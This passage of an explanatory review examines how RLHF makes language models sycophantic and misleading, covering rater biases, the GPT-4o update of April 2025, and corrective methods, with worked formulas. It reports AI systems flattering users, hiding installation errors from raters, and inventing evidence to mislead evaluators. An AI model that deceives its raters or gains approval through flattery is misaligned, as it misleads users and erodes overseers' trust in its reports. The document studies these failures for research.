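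The reward model clearly gets better at matching people's judgments only for jargon and vagueness. The added pairs teach it to associate a quality with losing responses rather than to ignore that quality. This helps when people dislike the quality and the model hasn't learned that they do. When people like the quality, as with lists, this training moves the model away from their preferences. The estimates for structure and agreement are in that direction, though both could be due to chance. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs, so some of the improvement may be specific to how GPT-4o adds jargon or vagueness.

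### Confidence and the errors it hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the responses' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68.

This could mean that people like assertive answers, or that better answers tend to be more assertive. But when the researchers checked a subset of responses themselves, they found that crowd workers had overlooked more factual errors in assertive responses. In cautious responses, the workers reported more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer. So at least part of the preference for confidence seems to come from misjudging accuracy.

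Suppose a rater values a true answer 2 points more than a false one and doesn't care about tone. If a confident tone raises the rater's estimate that an answer is true from 50% to 80%, it adds 0.6 points to the answer's apparent value. At $\beta = 1$, the rater will choose the confident version 65% of the time. A developer who assumes the comparisons reflect only what the rater values will infer that the rater likes confidence.

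Recent reward models still give higher scores to confident answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. When an answer was wrong, all five reward models usually scored the direct version above the hedged one, although a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. The tests don't show whether the models learned this from raters who were misled, raters who dislike hedging, or some other pattern in the data.

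### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters judge by incomplete evidence. Let $\zeta$ be everything that happened, $G(\zeta)$ its total reward and $o(\zeta)$ the part the rater saw. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what might have happened, and compares options by their expected reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data (and if what the rater sees involves no chance) it learns, up to a constant,

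$$G_{\text{obs}}(\zeta) = \sum_{\zeta'} B\big(\zeta' \mid o(\zeta)\big)\,G(\zeta').$$

This is how good the events look, and training then maximises it.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only a log. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user won't know to fix it. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation and a 20% chance that it hid a failure:

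| What happened | True reward | What the log contains | Reward the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 5 | Success message | 5 |
| Fails, error shown | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Fails, error hidden | −3 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| Agent skips it | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

An agent that shows errors earns 2 points on average, and one that hides them earns 1. But the rater estimates that hiding errors earns 2.2 points and showing them earns 2, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. The rater would prefer the agent that shows errors only if they believed the chance of a hidden failure was above one in three.

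Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the honest alternative because the rater overestimates it more. Its counterpart is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, and the agent can add a long report that reduces its value from 5 points to 4. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks it equally likely that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, will value it at 2.5 and so prefer the version with the report. Raters who dislike long output can therefore still reward it, because they have no other way to check that the agent did the work.

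Their main theorem applies when the rater's observations are deterministic. A policy that is optimal under RLHF but not under the true reward must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also optimal under RLHF. The same holds for DPO, because it fits its implicit reward to the same judgements.

The rater in this model chooses exactly as Boltzmann rationality predicts, given what they believe, so they are not irrational in the sense of the earlier theorem about planners and rewards. In the terms of Jeon and colleagues, the developer has used the wrong grounding, because the rater was choosing between beliefs about what happened and the developer treated this as a choice between the events themselves. IRL can in principle account for this difference. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while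 a version that was given the rater's beliefs found it in three.

But even knowing exactly what the rater believes may not be enough to work out what they value. If an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors, so no comparison can show how much the rater would mind the suppression. We also can't realistically know what a person believes about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead describes a belief by how strongly the person thinks certain features are present, though this can still leave some ambiguity.

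### How often evaluators err after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such effects in real evaluators. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements. The next table gives their overall error rate before and after RLHF, and how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times:

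| Task and training reward | Error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled evaluators far less often.

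These results came from an unusual setup, though researchers often cited them as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy received a passage cut so short that about 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from it. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two conditions or the study with human evaluators.

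According to the post, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators can't read everything. The experiment is a fair illustration of the theory of Lang and colleagues, since a reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme case of a rater with partial information. But it is poor evidence about how much RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the information it needs to recognise a correct answer.

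*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the rate before training. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

A rater can also see everything in a response and still misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from the problem Lang and colleagues studied, where the rater's loss doesn't extend beyond the conversation. A user may give confident advice about antibiotics a high rating at once, follow it, and find out a week later that it didn't help. Collecting the rating after that week would correct this mistake, but would not reveal an error the user never discovers.

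## How optimisation turns a biased reward into behaviour

A reward model that favours agreement makes an assistant sycophantic only when developers optimise a policy against it. How much the assistant's behaviour changes depends on what it already tended to write and how strongly they optimise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which agreement increases and trace them to raters' choices. They define a policy's sycophancy as the probability that its response endorses the user's belief, averaged over prompts where that belief is false. This definition excludes mistakes that a model would make whatever the user believed.

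### When optimisation increases agreement

Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since the optimal policy reweights the base policy by $\exp(\eta\,r)$, the rate of agreement after optimisation is the base policy's average of $A\exp(\eta\,r)$, divided by $Z(x)$, its average of $\exp(\eta\,r)$. Subtracting the original rate gives Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\;e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

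Since $Z(x)$ is positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the base policy's responses. The same formula holds for length, confidence or any other measurable behaviour.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance has a simpler form. Let $p$ be the share of base responses that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $\exp(\eta\,r)$ among agreeing and correcting responses. The change in the rate is then

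$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose the base policy agrees with the user about antibiotics 30% of the time, and that agreement scores 1 and correction scores 0. At $\eta = 1$, $m_0 = 1$, $m_1 = e \approx 2.72$ and $Z = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 2.72 \approx 1.52$. The probability of agreement rises by $0.21 \times 1.72/1.52$, or 24 percentage points, to 54%. With the same reward, the policy agrees 76% of the time at $\eta = 2$ and 98% of the time at $\eta = 5$.

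The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, so mild optimisation changes its behaviour little. A policy that agrees only 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time at $\eta = 1$. But each unit of $\eta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72, whatever their starting value, so the same policy would agree 60% of the time at $\eta = 5$. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification, which is true only when optimisation is mild.

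When $\eta$ is small, $\exp(\eta\,r)$ is roughly $1 + \eta\,r$, and the change in the rate is roughly

$$\eta\;p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones. In the example this predicts 51% at $\eta = 1$, not far from the exact 54%. Theorem 2 extends the result to a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, sycophancy increases under any sufficiently weak optimisation. It can still fall on some of the prompts, and those where the base policy is undecided count most.

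### Rare high scores and best-of-N

Under stronger optimisation, the kind of response with the higher mean reward can become less common, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections are dull and score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Corrections average 0.3, so weak optimisation favours agreement, which rises from 30% to 34% of responses at $\eta = 0.5$. Stronger optimisation concentrates the policy on the excellent corrections, and agreement falls to 29% at $\eta = 1$ and 7% at $\eta = 2$.

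Conversely, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average, because a few unusually persuasive responses that agree with the user may score higher still. The persuasive defences of misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study show that such responses exist. A developer who tests a lightly optimised model may therefore wrongly predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall in the final one.

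Best-of-N depends on the ranking of responses, and the size of the gaps between them is irrelevant. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a random base response scores no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $N-1$ samples must all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Theorem 3 follows by the same steps as Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\;U^{N-1}\big).$$

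If every agreeing response outscores every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all $N$ samples are corrections. If 30% of the model's responses agree with the user, the selected response agrees 51% of the time with two samples, 76% with four and 99.7% with sixteen. These figures would be the same whether the gap in scores was 0.01 points or 1. Real scores overlap, which weakens the effect. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a 1-point gap in the means raises agreement to 41% with two samples.

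### From raters' choices to the gap in reward

Since optimisation only reweights responses by their reward, Shapira and colleagues look for the source of the gap in the comparisons. Only pairs with one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$ can create it. For these pairs they define the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right].$$

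Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are differences in reward, so $\Delta = B$ with unlimited data. Theorem 4 states that, under this and other formulas for choice, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when $B$ is positive. If 73% of raters choose the agreeing response about antibiotics, $B$ is 1, the same gap that took the policy from 30% to 54% and then 76%.

Even a much smaller bias in the labels could produce a strongly sycophantic assistant. If agreement alone explained the 58% preference for inappropriate agreement in the HH-RLHF pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the reward gap would be 0.32 points. A policy that starts by agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 37% of the time at $\eta = 1$, 68% at $\eta = 5$ and 92% at $\eta = 10$.

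Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the gap is negative. Suppose four in five agreeing responses are mild, and raters prefer them to a correction 70% of the time. The remaining fifth urge the user to take a friend's leftover antibiotics, and raters prefer them only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are $0.8 \times 0.85 - 0.2 \times 3.89$, or about −0.10, because the antibiotic responses lose by a much larger margin than the mild ones win.

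This is less reassuring than it looks, because optimisation can drop the reckless responses and keep the mild ones, which still score 0.85 above a correction. If all corrections score 0, agreement in this example falls only while $\eta$ is below about 0.06, and by $\eta = 1$ it has risen from 30% to 45%.

Real raters also don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fitted model's average error in predicting how often agreement wins, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

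$$\Delta \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the reward is certain to favour agreement if the average error is below 9 percentage points. With $\delta = 0.01$, the error must be below 1 point, so the guarantee is weak where raters are nearly unanimous about some pairs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which $B$ is +0.32 but the fitted reward scores agreement 0.07 points lower. This can happen because a response's fitted score depends on all its comparisons, including those with responses of its own kind.

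The theorems assume an ideal pipeline with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to assign any score, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. That optimum can be extreme. At $\eta = 100$, the setting Wiliński and colleagues used for PARED, a gap of just 0.1 points would raise 30% agreement to more than 99.9%, but a training run of limited length may not get close to that. A reward model trained on finite data also has its own errors, which the policy can exploit and which could strengthen or reverse the predicted change.

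Shapira and colleagues suggest that $B$ may be positive because some raters share the user's misconception and choose the response that matches their own belief. They therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They did not test this. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they strongly preferred responses that agreed with invalid moral claims, but the site differs from the other datasets in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

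### Tilt toward agreement in public reward models

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the assistant's answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses from a model told to support the user's stance and 64 from the same model told to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models that other groups had trained on human comparisons.

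On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an answer. It was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so size alone did not remove the problem. On most prompts the correction had the higher reward, so the overall effect of optimisation depends on how large the reward gaps are as well as how many prompts have them.

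Agreement alone may not explain the measured gaps. The instruction to support the user probably also produced warmer, less hedged text, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Reward models have known biases about both length and hedging. The three reward models they tested are small by 2026 standards, and companies often train with larger, private ones.

Their second experiment tested whether the sign of the gap predicts whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As $N$ increased, the share of sycophantic answers grew in the first group and shrank in the second. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the answers, so some association was likely. But the gap came from another model's responses,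 written under special instructions, and its sign still predicted the direction of the change for ordinary samples.

They also compared this language model with a public version trained with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, because they did not optimise that version themselves against the rewards they had measured.

### Training against a judge that rewards agreement

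Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the training with an AI judge in place of a reward model learned from people. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that sound desirable but might lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each without any mention of sycophancy, but the one for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded its opposite.

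They then trained Llama 3.2 3B against each rubric for 1,000 steps, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The next table gives the average difference in inappropriate agreement between models trained on the two opposing rubrics:

| Training step | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 |
| 250 | +1.07 |
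| 500 | +1.66 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 |

By the end, all 20 values showed a difference in the expected direction, with the largest, about 6 points, for supportiveness. The differences grew steadily, as expected if optimisation amplifies a fixed bias in the reward. But the effect was modest. Models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The researchers also chose these values because they expected them to cause problems. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

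### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes it most fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

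OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account is more specific. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

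The theory shows how a moderate change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores the correction about antibiotics 1 point higher than the agreement, while users' ratings score the agreement 2 points higher. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the correction is ahead by 0.1 points. At 40%, the agreement is ahead by 0.2. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, optimisation at $\eta = 5$ would lower that rate to 21% with the 30% weighting and raise it to 54% with the 40% weighting. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give the weights it used for the reward signals.

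Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT researcher who had by then left OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces his comments.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the change. Its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it because of their response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to gain users'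 approval through flattery would do well on all of these, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

The accounts don't prove that the new signal was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and it published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In April it withdrew only the update. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, and Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

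### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models are generally less sycophantic, according to measurements that laboratories publish. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which users asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude, it was 18%, twice the rate in other conversations.

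Anthropic then generated artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back, and trained newer models on them. Another copy of Claude graded the responses against Anthropic's written principles, so users' approval did not enter this part of the reward. In a test on real conversations where earlier models had given in, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic notes that much else changes between models, so the new training data may not have caused the improvement.

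In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that measured only agreement would not have detected the increase in these replies.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. That result comes from the chat interface that ordinary users see. Tests through the API, which most researchers use, gave substantially different results, so published rates may not describe what users experience.

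Sycophancy has not disappeared. In November, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users objected. On prompts that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote to invite sycophancy, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models from five companies and several generations. This range suggests that training on human preferences does not lead to any particular level of sycophancy.

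### Agreement that enters with the prompt

The policy's behaviour also depends on the prompt, which increasingly includes information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts written for 953 fictional users, each described in a one-paragraph profile. The profiles raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, and the rate rose in every model.

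In the control conditions, a profile of a different user made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone wasn't enough to cause the increase. A long, unrelated conversation about science and programming lowered the rate by 1.45 points. A conversation of the same length in which a fictional user revealed their personality raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that user wasn't the one asking the question. The profile also had less effect when it was further from the question. With the science conversation between them, the total increase over the plain prompt was 2.42 points.

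The stakes for the user made no difference on average, which is worrying for medical questions like the one about antibiotics. The users were fictional and the prompts were designed to elicit agreement, so the results show how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often real users meet the problem. With GPT-4o, OpenAI saw cases where memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

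RLHF may be why a trained model responds differently when given a profile of the user. If raters rewarded responses that suited the user, optimisation could have taught the model to look for clues about what the user would like, such as those in a profile. But a model trained only on web text might also adapt to a described reader, since human writers do. Measuring the profile's effect on the same model before and after RLHF would help to separate these explanations. If the effect were just as large before RLHF, the reward could not have caused it.

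## Correcting the model of the rater, the labels or the reward

Developers can try to correct a reward that favours false agreement by changing the formula that links raters' choices to the reward, changing the choices the reward model learns from, or adjusting the reward after fitting it. All three require some idea of what raters really want, because developers can't tell from the choices alone which ones are mistakes.

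### Discounting choices that look biased

IRL suggests changing the model of the rater. The usual loss treats every comparison as equally reliable, with the same consistency coefficient $\beta$ for all of them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each comparison its own. They assume that people have true preferences which cognitive biases sometimes obscure. A language model acting as judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the choice. The comparison then gets

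$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\tau - D)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. The loss for the comparison is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]\big)$. In their larger experiment, $k$ was 30 and $\tau$ was 0.4, so a choice with $D = 0.3$ got a $\beta$ of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.5$ got 0.05. At these settings the formula comes close to keeping some labels and throwing out the rest.

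They used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. BRU has 205 questions, and CogBias has about 29,000. For each question they paired the unbiased answer with one that a biased person would give. No people rated these pairs. The researchers simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the unbiased one. They trained reward models on these labels, then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, Mistral, against each reward. The trained models gave the unbiased answer this often:

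| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42% | 41% |
| Trained with a fixed or random $\beta$ | about 2% | 9–10% |
| Trained with $\beta$ set by the judge | 68% | 49% |

The BRU test had only 21 questions, too few to show that the method improved on the untrained model. The improvement on CogBias is clear, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed.

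The improvement depended on how well the judge could identify the more biased answer. For the 21 biases where it did so more than 85% of the time, the trained model beat the fixed-$\beta$ version by over 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge was close to chance, the gain was at most 1 point. For CogBias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the cases where the judge's scores ran in the wrong direction, and reversed them.

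### Whether a discount can reverse a majority

No positive $\beta$ makes a vote for the wrong response count as evidence for the right one. The method still worked on labels that were 75% biased because the discount depends on which response the rater chose.

Suppose instead that $\beta$ depended only on the prompt and the two responses, and that 73% of raters prefer the response that agrees with the user about antibiotics to the one that corrects them. The fitted gap $\Delta$, the reward of the agreement minus that of the correction, satisfies $\beta\Delta = 1$. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gap, because the same majority among noisier raters implies a larger difference in value. A low $\beta$ also makes the reward model learn more slowly from the pair, so the gap may stay small in a short training run, but neither effect can change its sign.

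Now let votes for the agreement have coefficient $\beta_a$ and votes for the correction $\beta_c$. If a share $q$ of raters choose the agreement, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -q\log\sigma(\beta_a\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta_c\Delta).$$

Its slope at $\Delta = 0$ is $\tfrac12\big[(1-q)\beta_c - q\beta_a\big]$. The loss is convex, so the fitted reward favours the correction exactly when $(1-q)\beta_c > q\beta_a$. With $q = 0.73$ and $\beta_c = 1$, this requires $\beta_a$ below 0.37:

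| $\beta$ for votes for the agreement | Fitted reward of the correction minus the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.1 | +1.8 |

So discounting can recover the right ranking if some raters chose the correction and the judge knows to trust them. If every rater had chosen the agreement, no discount would help. The size of the gap also depends heavily on $\beta_a$, which measures the judge's suspicion, not how much better the correction is. Strictly, this is no longer a model of choice, since the two probabilities it assigns don't add up to one, and it is closer to editing the labels.

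An ablation by Horter and colleagues fits this analysis. When the discount depended only on whether the question tended to provoke bias, the model gave the unbiased answer on BRU 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed $\beta$. When the discount depended on the chosen answer, it did so 54.6% of the time. More bias in the labels also made recovery harder, with accuracy on CogBias falling from 83% with equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels to 54% with five biased labels for each unbiased one.

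Subtracting the bias from the log-odds, as in the earlier example, could also reverse a majority, but we can't estimate the size of the bias from comparisons.

### Changing who rates and what they rate

Someone who thinks of the reward model as an ordinary classifier would rather fix its training data. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, so one proposal is to have other people rate them. Suppose one response agrees that antibiotics kill viruses, and people who hold this belief choose it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If believers write the prompts and rate the responses, the agreeing response wins 80% of comparisons and scores 1.4 points higher than the alternative. If other people rate the responses and 30% of them share the belief, it wins 45% of comparisons and scores 0.2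 points lower.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet run the comparison. Separating the roles would help less with misconceptions that most people share. It also wouldn't affect raters who know the facts but choose the response that feels more supportive, which Shapira and colleagues give as another possible source of the bias. Another drawback is that the person who wrote a prompt usually knows best what they were asking for.

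Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters. They base this on the Community Alignment data, where annotators from five countries showed almost no overall preference for agreeable responses. But adding raters helps only if their errors differ, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. Many developers check quality by measuring how often raters agree, which doesn't detect a bias that all the raters share.

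Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend balancing the data by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to criticism, and what the claim is about. In the earlier example of raters who mostly reward warranted agreement, users were right in 80% of comparisons, and a reward model that couldn't recognise false claims scored agreement 0.94 higher. Reweighting the data so that users are right half the time reduces the gap to 0.41. The gap reaches zero only when about three quarters of the claims are false, and beyond that point the reward model penalises agreement even with users who are right.

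Balancing would therefore help most with a reward model that can distinguish true claims from false ones but was trained on too few false ones to learn that raters treat them differently. It does not correct for raters who like flattery, because they choose agreement just as often whatever the mix of true and false claims. It also requires someone to decide which claims are valid. Someone must similarly decide which qualities are unwanted before adding training pairs in which those qualities always lose, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and vagueness.

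### Sycophancy from labels that look neutral

A language model can become more sycophantic during preference training even when no label looks wrong. This happened to OLMo 3 during DPO. Its developers published its training data, including the comparisons they used for DPO. In most of these, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so no rater had to choose between them.

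Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had a language model check the responses for sycophancy. It flagged fewer than 1%, and more of those were rejected than preferred. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that about 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons produce the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset at random without weakening the effect.

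The suspected cause is that DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one when users push back, and its text may contain traces of this that readers can't see. A reward for resembling a demonstrator has the same fault, since it rewards every difference between two authors. Filtering works on individual labels, so it can't remove a faint pattern present across all of them.

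### A penalty on agreement

The remaining option is to keep the labels as they are and change the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They seek the policy closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to $\pi^*$, the optimum of ordinary RLHF, among those that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does.

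Their Theorem 6 shows that this policy is the optimum for a corrected reward, $r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$, where $A$ again marks responses that endorse the false belief. To find the penalty $\lambda$, let $p$ be the base policy's rate of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ again be the averages of $\exp(\eta\,r)$ among agreeing and correcting responses. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $\exp(-\eta\lambda)$, so the rate of agreement after optimisation is

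$$\frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\eta\lambda}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\eta\lambda} + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

This equals $p$ when $m_1 e^{-\eta\lambda} = m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The maximum covers prompts where optimisation already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed.

To see why no other policy does better, call this one $\pi_\lambda$ and take any policy $\pi$ that meets the limit. Expanding the logarithms gives

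$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi^*) + \eta\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]\big).$$

The last term can't be negative when $\lambda > 0$, because $\pi_\lambda$ agrees exactly as often as the limit allows. So $\pi$ is at least as far from $\pi^*$ as $\pi_\lambda$ is. The penalty also doesn't change the odds under $\pi^*$ between any two agreeing responses, or between any two corrections, so if raters rewarded clear writing, that effect remains within each group.

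In the running example, where agreement scores 1 and correction 0, $m_1/m_0 = e$ at $\eta = 1$, so $\lambda^* = 1$. This penalty cancels the gap in scores, and the rate of agreement falls from 54% back to 30%. The same penalty works at every $\eta$, but only because all responses of the same kind have the same score. In the example where one correction in ten was excellent and scored 3, the right penalty is 0.4 at $\eta = 0.5$ and zero at $\eta = 1$.

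Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though agreement can still become more common on some prompts if it becomes less common on others. They have not tested either version in training.

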